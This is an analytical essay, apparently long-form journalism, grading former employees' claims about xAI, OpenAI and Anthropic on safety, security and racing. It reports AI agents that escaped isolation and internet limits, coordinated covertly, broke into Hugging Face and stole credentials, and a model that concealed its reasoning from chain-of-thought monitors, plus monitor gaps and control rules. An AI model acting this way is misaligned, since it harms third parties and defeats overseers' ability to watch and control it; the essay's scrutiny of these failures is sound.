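Ofcom opened its investigation of X on 12 January 2026. Its case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), still listed the case as open on 14 October, with no finding that X had broken the law over the images. Ofcom had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. If it has reasonable grounds to think that X failed to meet them, it must publish a provisional view and let the company reply before making a final decision. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

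Ofcom found that some accounts could see pornography on X without proving their age. This fault was not directly connected to the Grok reports, and X fixed it. Ofcom could not investigate how people made illegal images on the separate Grok service, because the law did not fully cover chatbots.

The European Commission had not reached a decision by 3 December, according to Vergnolle. She examined the three annual reports in which X had to assess the risks of its service and found that none mentioned Grok. One described the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Her reading supports the view that X did not take the danger seriously, though X wrote the reports as a social network and they don't show what xAI's engineers tested. The EU's €120 million fine against X in late 2025, described in Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée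 fin 2025* (2026), was not a finding about Grok's images.

Even a decision against X might not settle whether the former employees' claims were true. The British and European cases concern the platform's legal duties, and the size of a company's safety team doesn't determine whether it meets them. Musk's trial against OpenAI added little beyond Campbell's speculative comparison of the two labs. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* reports that Musk testified that OpenAI could not be safe because it sought a profit, and later acknowledged that xAI is also a for-profit company.

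### Grades

Most of the claims about OpenAI are untested. ChatGPT had carried advertisements for only about eight months by October 2026, and the adult mode never reached the public. The evidence on xAI is stronger, although much of it concerns events before the former employees spoke.

| Claim | Claimant | Grade | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI was already eroding its rule on engagement | Hitzig | *Untested* | The internal targets it used when choosing between versions of ChatGPT |
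| OpenAI's first advertisements would follow its rules | Hitzig | *Untested* | An independent comparison of answers with and without advertisements |
| Later advertisements would break them | Hitzig | *Untested* | The same comparison, repeated over several years |
| The adult mode would harm users and endanger children | Beiermeister | *Untested* | OpenAI's promised research, or a launch |
| OpenAI's accusation of discrimination was false | Beiermeister | *Disputed* | The complaint file and witnesses |
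| Safety work had little standing at xAI | Two former employees | *Corroborated* | Publication of the staffing records |
| There was "zero safety whatsoever" at xAI | A former employee | *Undercut*, if taken literally | – |
| Musk wanted fewer safeguards because he saw safety as censorship | A former employee | *Disputed* | His instructions to the people building Grok |
| xAI fired Kim for raising safety concerns | Kim | *Untested* | His emails, and testimony from his supervisors |

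## Claims that labs' security was too weak

In 2024 three former OpenAI employees, Leopold Aschenbrenner, William Saunders and Jan Leike, said the company needed to do more about security. They did not all mean the same thing by the word, which covers several dangers. Outsiders such as foreign spies might break in and steal a model. Employees might take a copy of one. AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves using tools such as a web browser, might act outside the limits their developers set.

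A defence against one of these dangers may do little against another. A company could keep every spy off its network and still let hundreds of engineers copy its models, and restricting those engineers would not stop an agent from attacking somebody else's website. An incident of one kind, such as a break-in by a hacker, is therefore poor evidence about the other dangers, such as an agent getting out of control.

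A model's weights, the numbers set during training, are usually its most valuable part to a thief. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips could run the model without the lab's safeguards. A thief could also steal the lab's training methods, which would help a rival build a similar model.

### Aschenbrenner's memo to the board

Aschenbrenner worked on the Superalignment team until OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024. In 2023, he wrote an internal memo about theft by foreign states. He told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that he had considered OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to protect its model weights or its most important technical secrets. He showed the memo to a few colleagues and a couple of the company's leaders, who mostly called it helpful. A few weeks later, after what he described as a major security incident, he sent it to a couple of board members. By his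 account, OpenAI's leaders were very unhappy about this and he received an official warning. He also says the warning contributed to his dismissal, but OpenAI denies that it did.

OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said the company appreciated Aschenbrenner's concerns but disagreed with many of his later claims, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times article. CryptoSlate quotes a fuller version of her statement, in which she specifically rejected his descriptions of OpenAI's security but, as quoted, did not explain what he had got wrong. Matt Knight, OpenAI's head of security, told the Times that the company had started investing in security "years before ChatGPT". That could be true even if Aschenbrenner was right, since a company can invest in security for years and still be unable to stop a foreign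 intelligence service.

Aschenbrenner was holding OpenAI to a very high standard. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, testified to Congress in June 2024 about how Chinese hackers used his company's systems to attack US government networks. If Microsoft could not keep them out, a much younger company probably could not either. Aschenbrenner may well have been right that a determined state could steal from OpenAI, but the same was true of most companies, so this does not show that OpenAI was careless. Better evidence would be a list of affordable precautions the company had neglected. The memo might contain one, but it does not appear to be public.

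### The intrusion of 2023

The Times article also revealed a break-in that OpenAI had kept from the public for more than a year. In early 2023, a hacker got into the company's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. Two people familiar with the incident told the Times that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

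OpenAI's executives told employees about the break-in at a meeting in April 2023. According to the same two people, the executives decided not to announce it publicly because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, so they did not consider the break-in a threat to national security. They did not tell the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

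Because no customer data was stolen, OpenAI could reasonably say it didn't owe its customers a warning. But that doesn't address the loss of design details, the kind of secret Aschenbrenner later wanted the company to protect. The executives' judgement about national security depended on who they believed the hacker was, and they gave up one way of checking that belief by not going to the FBI.

The intrusion gives Aschenbrenner's claim some support. If one person acting alone could read OpenAI's technical discussions, a state with far greater resources probably could have too. The intrusion supports his concern about technical secrets more than his concern about weights, because the hacker did not reach the models. The break-in also does not show how well OpenAI protected its secrets after dealing with it.

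The intrusion was probably not the incident that led Aschenbrenner to write to the board, although the Times reported that he had alluded to it on a podcast. Bourgeois said, in a statement quoted by CryptoSlate, that OpenAI had dealt with the intrusion and told its board before Aschenbrenner joined. Aschenbrenner told Patel that the major incident happened a few weeks after he wrote his memo, when he already worked there. According to a footnote in Patel's transcript, an item previously linked at that point was not the incident Aschenbrenner meant. If these accounts are right, there was a second serious incident in 2023 that OpenAI has never publicly described. *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (Saunders and Kokotajlo, 2024) referred to a major breach and "a series of other internal security concerns" but did not describe them.

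Morris's (2024) news article *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* reported the intrusion alongside a separate flaw in ChatGPT's Mac app, which had stored users' conversations without encrypting them. OpenAI fixed the app after an engineer pointed this out. The flaw put users' privacy at risk, but it has no bearing on whether a foreign state could steal a model.

The claim that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign states is *disputed*. There is no public evidence that a state has stolen a model from OpenAI. This is only mildly reassuring, because a competent spy would try to leave no trace and OpenAI did not tell the public about one earlier break-in.

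### Saunders's testimony about staff

Saunders was more concerned about OpenAI's own staff. He told a Senate subcommittee on 17 September 2024 that for long periods OpenAI had vulnerabilities that would have let him or "hundreds of other engineers" bypass its access controls and steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4 (*Written Testimony of William Saunders*, 2024).

Saunders claimed that hundreds of engineers could get past the controls meant to limit their access to GPT-4. That is more serious than hundreds of engineers being allowed to use the model, which would not be surprising, since many need access to do their jobs. He did not say that anyone had bypassed the controls, and he was describing the period before he resigned in February 2024.

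Saunders explained the vulnerabilities by telling the subcommittee that OpenAI had a goal called "maintaining research velocity" and was reluctant to adopt security measures that would slow researchers down or give them extra work, according to the transcript published by Tech Policy Press. This is plausible, since stricter controls usually take up researchers' time. A company could reasonably accept some risk of theft to avoid such delays while its models were not very dangerous. Whether OpenAI's choice was sensible depends on how serious the vulnerabilities were and how long it left them open, but Saunders gave no dates or technical details.

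OpenAI does not appear to have answered this claim directly, though it had given a more general answer before the hearing. In July 2024, five senators asked OpenAI how it would stop foreign adversaries from stealing its models or research, and whether employees had raised concerns about its cybersecurity, in a letter published by Senator Brian Schatz's office. In his reply, Jason Kwon cited the new Safety and Security Committee, which was reviewing OpenAI's processes, according to NDTV. Its members included Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency. But setting up a committee does not restrict anyone's access to a model, and Saunders was talking about weaknesses that predated it.

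The 2023 intrusion doesn't settle the matter either. The hacker didn't reach the models, but that is weak evidence of what staff could have done, because an engineer starts with passwords, permissions and knowledge of the company's systems that an outside hacker lacks. Kokotajlo's signature on the letter about SB 1047 adds little support, because the letter's security concerns are general and he signed it jointly with Saunders.

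Saunders's claim is *untested*. OpenAI could test it by publishing a dated security audit, or records showing when it found and fixed the vulnerabilities. Either would be easier to release now than in 2024, because it would cover old systems and a model that is no longer among the most capable.

### What Leike meant by monitoring

Leike's resignation post was less specific. He listed security and monitoring among the subjects that needed more effort, but did not describe a breach or say what kind of monitoring he meant. A lab might monitor its users for misuse, its employees for theft, or its models for misbehavior.

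At the hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal read part of the post aloud and asked the witnesses whether they agreed. Saunders, who had worked under Leike, took him to be worried about several problems. OpenAI would first have to prevent the theft of a dangerous model before the company knew what it could do. It would also have to deal with models that might be smarter than their supervisors and might start to cause harm on their own. This is Saunders's interpretation, but it fits the Superalignment team's work.

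Altman agreed with Leike in general terms but did not say what OpenAI would do about monitoring. The company invested in it over the next two years, but an incident in July 2026 showed how much the monitoring still missed.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit software weaknesses. The agents were supposed to work alone and without access to the wider internet, but they found ways around both limits. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account.

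OpenAI's models had never correctly answered 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. Agents looked for answers in other companies' systems instead of stopping. They obtained some private data, passwords and other credentials from Hugging Face. Some agents refused to take part and described the attack as unethical in their messages or written reasoning. OpenAI said the incident did not affect its customers' data.

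| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left the first message for other agents, during training | – |
| Late May | Reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw the messages and the internet access |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded an internal service and put it out of action | Opened a security incident, repaired the service and resumed testing |
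| 8 July | Regained contact with one another and internet access | – |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face and extended their access | – |
| 19–21 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | Received an alert, traced the activity to Hugging Face and disclosed its role |

OpenAI already had a tool that might have caught this. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and an automated monitor can search this text for signs of trouble. OpenAI ran such monitors on many of its largest training runs and on most of its employees' use of coding agents, but not on the tests that led to the break-in.

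OpenAI had a reason to reduce some safeguards during these tests, because it couldn't find out what the models could do if they refused to attack anything. But this didn't justify leaving the monitors off, since reading an agent's reasoning doesn't make the agent less capable. Monitoring takes computing power, and OpenAI said it would now devote significantly more to it. Leaving the tests unmonitored was therefore partly a decision about resources, which is close to what Leike had complained about.

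OpenAI said its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This estimate is probably generous, because the company improved its monitors after the incident using what it had learned about the behaviour they should have caught. The version it had in early July might have done worse. Even an earlier alert might not have been enough. One internal team noticed warning signs in late May, but the leaders who handled the outage on 5 July did not understand how much the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several such signs and failed to act on them.

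OpenAI accepted much of the blame. It called the incident a "warning shot", said it should never have happened, and admitted weaknesses in how it had passed on and responded to early warnings. METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups, also investigated the agents' behaviour. In a letter of 2 September, US congressman Greg Casar complained that OpenAI had not released the logs he had asked for (Representative Casar's office, 2026). He said OpenAI's answers revealed significant security errors both by the company and in the outside software it relied on.

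The warning that OpenAI needed to do more about monitoring is *borne out*, at least for its internal tests, by the company's own account. Leike did not predict the incident itself, since his post never mentioned agents or cybersecurity tests. His broader fear that OpenAI was on the wrong course is harder to judge. The company had built monitors that worked well in its later checks, which counts against the idea that it had ignored the problem. But more than two years after Leike asked for greater effort, it had not used them on some of its riskiest work.

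### New controls and a less readable model

After the incident, OpenAI paused some training and tightened its controls. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever it trains or tests a tool-using model at least as capable as GPT‑5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in July. It is also isolating risky work from the internet and further restricting access to model weights. If a monitor raises one of the most serious alerts and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

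The 30-minute rule addresses a failure in May, when people saw warning signs and the work continued. Staff no longer have to prove that something is wrong before they stop a run. It is too early to say whether they will follow the rule when an important project is at stake. OpenAI's long-term plan is to have severe cases shut down automatically.

The other weakness is that these monitors depend on a model's written reasoning. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it disclosed that this more powerful model was "less monitorable" and sometimes showed signs of concealing its reasoning, as Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) pointed out in a letter of 9 September. OpenAI also requires the monitoring for its own tool-using work with Astra-class models, but a monitor can miss a plan that the model doesn't write down. In such cases, the company will have to rely more on isolation and on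 watching what agents do.

Blumenthal also cited researchers who had found messages on an abandoned German website from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. According to the letter, the agents had used the site to communicate for weeks and may have tried to impersonate its administrators. If the researchers are right, OpenAI's monitoring had missed more than the activity around Hugging Face. However, the messages alone don't prove that the agents were OpenAI's, because anyone can put the company's name in a message.

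### Other incidents, and what they mean for theft

Anthropic disclosed a similar problem on 30 July 2026, when it said its models had breached three organisations. In September OpenAI disclosed another incident, from June, involving a portal for Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older people. Both disclosures are relevant to whether labs can keep their agents within limits, but neither is evidence that a spy or an employee stole a model.

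Anthropic's disclosure also complicates Leike's explanation of what had gone wrong at OpenAI. He said the company had put products ahead of safety, and he left it for Anthropic, which presents itself as the more careful lab. If agents from both companies broke into other organisations' systems, OpenAI's culture cannot be the whole explanation. Anthropic may have had the same commercial pressures, or capable agents may be hard to control even for a lab that tries to be careful.

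The Hugging Face incident is weak evidence for or against Aschenbrenner's warning, because the agents began inside OpenAI's own systems and so did not test the defences meant to keep out a foreign intelligence service. It is slightly more relevant to Saunders's claim. The agents gained administrator access to a research cluster, and a dishonest employee with the same skills might have done so too. But the cluster supported the virtual machines on which agents ran, and OpenAI's account describes no theft of a model's weights. The incident also involved the company's systems as they were in 2026, more than two years after Saunders left.

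The agents' success does make the theft of a model's weights more dangerous. In June 2024 Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the Times that it would probably not be hugely harmful to society if someone else owned her company's latest model. A lab that agreed with her could reasonably have put other work ahead of guarding its weights. OpenAI's July 2026 research model could help break into another company's servers without anyone asking it to, and a thief who had its weights could run it without a monitor.

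## Warnings that labs were racing and would not slow down

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, eight weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing. Four days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down. By December OpenAI had paused some of its training and shelved a release, and Anthropic had put off training its next model. Whether these decisions count for or against the warnings depends on what the researchers claimed and why the labs slowed down.

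### What the four researchers claimed

In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo lost confidence in how OpenAI would behave around the time of AGI. That October, Miles Brundage judged that no lab was ready, but he was describing only the labs' state at the time. Neither man said that a lab would refuse to slow down.

Mrinank Sharma, who had worked on sycophancy and defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, left Anthropic on 9 February 2026. He wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", in himself, at the company and in society. He also wrote that the world was in peril from a series of interconnected crises, though Gizmodo pointed out that he did not name them.

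Coxon made the broadest charge. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake for civilisation. People at Anthropic had, but they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as careful, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. He had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic earlier that year because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, and he found the company's efforts sincere. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek article based on his Wall Street Journal interview, reports that he had concluded no company could build AGI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

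He did not rule out such a slowdown. In the thread, which Yeniçağ published in Turkish under the title *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he was optimistic about coordination and thought warning shots such as the Hugging Face attack had made an agreement among American labs more feasible. He was less optimistic about preventing a global race, which he thought might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

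Some journalists thought there was too little in the thread to check. Fortune (2026) reported that Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting" and that Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said he had revealed no specific wrongdoing. Their criticism is fair about misconduct. But a claim that competition sets the pace can be supported without secret documents, because the companies have often explained in public why they will not stop.

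### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic gave the clearest explanation when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the published rules on which safeguards its models need as they become more capable. Since 2023, the policy had included a promise to pause development if Anthropic lacked adequate safeguards for a more capable model, and to resume only once it had them. The promise applied whatever other labs were doing.

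Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer hold back if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new version relies more on publishing plans for improving safety and regular reports on risk. Anthropic also committed to matching its rivals' safety efforts.

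Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if the company stopped training while its competitors continued. According to Fortune, the company described the change as a pragmatic response to new political and competitive conditions rather than a surrender to the market.

Kaplan's argument has some force. If Anthropic stopped and nobody else did, the most capable models would come from labs it considers less careful, and Anthropic would have less money for safety research and less influence over regulation. The old promise might also have tempted the company to declare weak safeguards adequate rather than stop.

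But a promise to stop matters most when stopping is hardest, and Anthropic withdrew this one as stopping became harder. If every lab will pause only when it is well ahead, none will pause in a close race. Amodei wrote in November that the leading American companies "are rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The condition for a pause may therefore seldom be met.

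Coxon said seven months later that Anthropic was in a race that shaped its safety decisions. The change is good evidence for that claim, which is *borne out*, because Anthropic gave its competitors' progress as a reason for removing a limit on its own progress. The change does not show that the company trained a model without adequate safeguards, and Coxon told Mills that he had not seen it compromise safety to keep up.

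The new policy appeared 15 days after Sharma's letter but does not confirm his claim about Anthropic, which remains untested. He may have known the policy was coming, but he mentioned no policy, decision or date, and readers could have applied his remark about values to almost anything unpopular that Anthropic did that spring. A company also takes longer than two weeks to rewrite such a policy, so the timing is weak evidence of why he left.

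### Support from inside the labs

Samuel Marks, who leads an Anthropic team that works on overseeing models, replied to Coxon's thread with his own. Writing in a personal capacity, he said that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He wrote that companies carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He said researchers have no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that can nudge them towards better behaviour. Evan Hubinger had already agreed publicly that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence.

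Marks and Hubinger both know the research from their own work. Their posts corroborate Brundage's claim that no lab was ready for AGI, at least in Anthropic's case. If the company had no plan for superintelligence in 2026, it had none in October 2024. But AGI is a lower bar, so a lab might be ready for it without being ready for superintelligence.

Support for slowing down also predates Coxon's resignation. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to support a way to "deliberately pace" AI development, according to The National. Nolan put the number at more than 1,300. The signatures suggest that many other employees shared Coxon's concerns, though people who sign a petition may know little about their employer's decisions.

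The day before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that the world was unprepared for a rapid rise in AI. He hoped "for voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace until shared safety bars are established". Mint, citing Bloomberg's sources, reported that Altman told a staff meeting that week that OpenAI might slow its most advanced work, perhaps together with other labs, though some might not agree. These statements weaken Coxon's suggestion that "many" people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, at least as it applies to the company's leaders. They don't show what most of its researchers think.

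Amodei (2026) went furthest, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His first reason was that, since about the summer, AI had been helping to build its successors and progress had become drastically faster. His second was the Hugging Face attack, which he urged every lab to treat as if it had happened to them. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits, and that governments then seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian states.

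Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk also backed the essay, but said research was unlikely to slow and companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. Under Musk's approach, a lab could keep building more powerful models as fast as before.

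Amodei wrote that Anthropic had tried to put caution before speed and prudence before profit, and he did not concede that it had been irresponsible. He argued that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of capable agents. On this view, Anthropic was right to continue then and is right to slow down now. The argument is coherent, but it means that the company had to help build the dangerous systems before it could study them, which is the reasoning Coxon rejected.

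People dispute whether the two companies were acting irresponsibly. Hubinger endorsed Coxon's account of the danger but still thought Anthropic was trying its best. Even people who agree on all the facts can disagree about whether it is responsible to take part in a race when leaving it might make the outcome worse.

### What the labs held back

OpenAI and Anthropic had both slowed some work by the time Coxon resigned, and they did more afterwards.

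| Announced or reported in 2026 | Lab | What it held back | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models, for two weeks; its largest planned training run, until 28 August | The Hugging Face attack |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Some training of unreleased models, for several weeks | Incidents in which its models took unauthorised actions |
| By 25 September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | Further incidents involving its agents |
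| 28 September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal safety tests |
| 26 October | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, by at least six weeks | To improve security and alignment; no incident, by Amodei's account |

These acts undercut the literal claim that labs would not slow down at all, but they are much weaker evidence against the claim that competition makes labs go too fast.

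The training pauses of August and September followed incidents. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that Anthropic's pause came after two incidents disclosed in late July. Accounts differ on which incident prompted OpenAI's September pause. The Press Trust of India linked it to an agent that got past internet restrictions on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

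A careful company would stop work after its agents had attacked somebody else's systems, but so would a reckless one that feared regulators, lawsuits and the loss of customers. If the probability of a pause were, say, 0.95 for a careful company and 0.8 for a reckless one, seeing a pause would hardly help anyone tell them apart. The incidents are stronger evidence for the warnings than the pauses are against them, though they don't prove that haste was the cause.

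Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved some teams to security work and let each return only when it had met set criteria. Such criteria are better than a fixed number of days because they make the length of the pause depend on whether the work is finished. OpenAI told reporters in September that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model. It started this run less than two months after the attack, so the August pause delayed the race without ending it. Axios noted that both labs were slowing some work but that "neither is stopping".

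OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence in OpenAI's favour. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. OpenAI apparently found this fault before customers did and cancelled a planned launch because of it. In April 2025, by contrast, it released an update to GPT-4o despite some testers' misgivings. But shelving a release does not stop a company from using the model internally or training the next one.

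A similar example at Anthropic predates Coxon's resignation. Amodei wrote on X in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up a large part of a lead of several months, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post. A company that cared only about winning would be less likely to give up months of sales. But the delay did not stop Anthropic from using Mythos to help develop its successors.

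### Since October

Anthropic has since delayed pretraining its next model, a decision that its critics find harder to dismiss. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed rules for frontier labs and said that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining from November to January to protect the model's weights and improve alignment. According to Lotz, Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible fear of one had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

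Anthropic did not have a long lead over its competitors, so the delay appears to go further than version 3.0 of its policy required. The company also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work from teams including reinforcement learning and pretraining, and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious they were, but it suggests the company had a lot of security work left when it had originally meant to start training.

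Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, so nobody can check the delay. This is partly right, but Anthropic had also disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on 26 October for its stock market listing, and a company that misleads investors in a prospectus risks legal penalties. Tech Trenches accepts for this reason that Anthropic postponed something. The prospectus also listed slower progress as a risk to investors, which counts against Anthropic having invented the delay to impress them.

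The delay affected a future model, and Anthropic went on selling new ones. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

A METR estimate published that month is more awkward for Anthropic. METR worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October and found that the models' ability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), according to Tech Trenches. About 80% of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted the finding with Amodei's calls to slow down. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check the estimate.

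A rough calculation puts six weeks in proportion. Suppose that Anthropic stopped improving its models completely for six weeks of a year and worked at twice the old speed for the other 46. It would still make as much progress as in 92 weeks at the old speed. If *g* is the speed-up, the company would have to stop for

52 × (1 − 1/*g*) weeks

to bring a year's progress back to the old level. That is 26 weeks if *g* is 2, and 12 weeks even at METR's lowest estimate of 1.3. Anthropic did not stop completely either, because it continued smaller-scale research during the delay. It may still have used the time well, since six weeks is long enough to fix many weaknesses in security. But the delay does not show that Anthropic was improving its models more slowly than it had a year earlier.

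The company's new waiting period has the same limitation. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. The wait addresses the feedback loop that METR measured, which withholding a model from customers doesn't. But Amodei wants the law to make every frontier lab wait about 60 to 90 days. Anthropic calls the 14-day wait an experiment and may lengthen it. For now, the company will accept a much shorter delay on its own than it is asking for if its rivals must also wait, which fits both Kaplan's reasoning and Coxon's description of a race.

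Tech Trenches describes a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, which Politico reported on 16 October. Under the bill, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt. The bill would also have overridden some state safety rules. On 18 October an Anthropic policy lead said the company would revise the language on state law, and in November Amodei argued that states should be free to go further in most areas. He may have changed his mind, or the company may have sought weaker rules in private because it thought Congress would pass nothing stronger.

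OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day as Amodei's second essay. Altman and Greg Brockman called for adjustable limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, to be raised only when a lab proves it can manage the risks of the next level. They also wanted common rules so that a cautious company would not lose to less careful ones. Coxon's claim that OpenAI, too, is under pressure from the race is therefore *corroborated*. The proposal contains no numerical limit, deadline or means of enforcement, so nobody can yet check whether OpenAI is following it.

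Amodei still rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", but writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei does not explain how the company would reach that conclusion. The objection matters because Anthropic has already withdrawn one promise to pause, and the new one depends even more on its leaders' judgement.

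### Forecasts

Coxon's prediction that Anthropic would cut corners under pressure is still untested. Records showing that Anthropic skipped a review to stay on schedule would confirm it. Refuting it would be harder because he set no deadline for it.

Kokotajlo's forecast about OpenAI can be tested only once the time of AGI has begun. OpenAI told reporters in early September 2026 that its latest model represented AGI, according to Reporter.gr, and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, also declared that AGI had arrived. If they are right, people can already judge OpenAI's behavior by evidence such as the unmonitored tests and the shelved release. But OpenAI and Nvidia profit from saying that AGI has arrived, and others dispute it. Kokotajlo's claim therefore remains *untested* too.

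Kokotajlo put dates on his expectations only after he left. In April 2025 he and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI outperforms the best human programmers by March 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. In one of its two endings, the labs keep racing and AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's own median estimate for AGI was 2028, so readers who treat 2027 as his firm prediction hold him to an earlier date than he gave.

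His organisation, the AI Futures Project, later graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It found that measurable progress was about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the scenario's descriptions of events were roughly on track. The project was grading its own work, but it reported that its quantitative predictions had been too aggressive.

If progress from April 2025 ran at a constant 65% of the predicted pace, superhuman programmers would take about 35 months to arrive instead of 23, which would be March 2028. Superintelligence would take about 49 months instead of 32, which would be May 2029. These dates assume that 2025's pace continues, but METR's finding suggests that at least one lab has since sped up. The grade shows that progress in the first year was slower than the scenario predicted, but it is weak evidence about the scenario's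 most important predictions, which concern 2027 and later.

| Person | Forecast | Earliest fair date for a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, 2024 | AGI by 2027 is plausible | End of 2027 |
| Kokotajlo and co-authors, 2025 | Superhuman programmers by March 2027 in their scenario | March 2027, or later if judged by his own median |
| Coxon, 2026 | Things could be out of control by the end of 2027 | End of 2027 |
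| Coxon, 2026 | Builders of AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Now for the belief; 2030 for the danger |

In the last forecast, Coxon reported what people in the industry believe. Hubinger and Marks confirmed that serious fear of extinction is common in the industry, but neither confirmed the date. Hubinger put the risk above 10% "within the next decade", which runs to 2036, while Coxon's period ends around 2030. Nolan compares Hubinger's number with a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome, but the survey result, as she reports it, has no ten-year limit.

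Reaching 2030 safely would be only weak evidence about how high the risk had been. An estimate of a 10% chance of disaster gives a safe outcome a probability of 90%, while an estimate of 1% gives it 99%. A safe outcome would therefore lower the odds of the 10% estimate against the 1% estimate by only about 9%. Near misses and the measured reliability of safeguards could be better evidence of which estimate was closer, and researchers can study both before 2030.

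## Claims that stayed disputed, and cases where the lab's account held up

Unlike forecasts, which can be checked when their dates arrive, some claims about past events may never be settled, because the evidence is in a personnel file or depends on what a manager was thinking. Examples include claims about why OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister and Leopold Aschenbrenner.

### Why OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner

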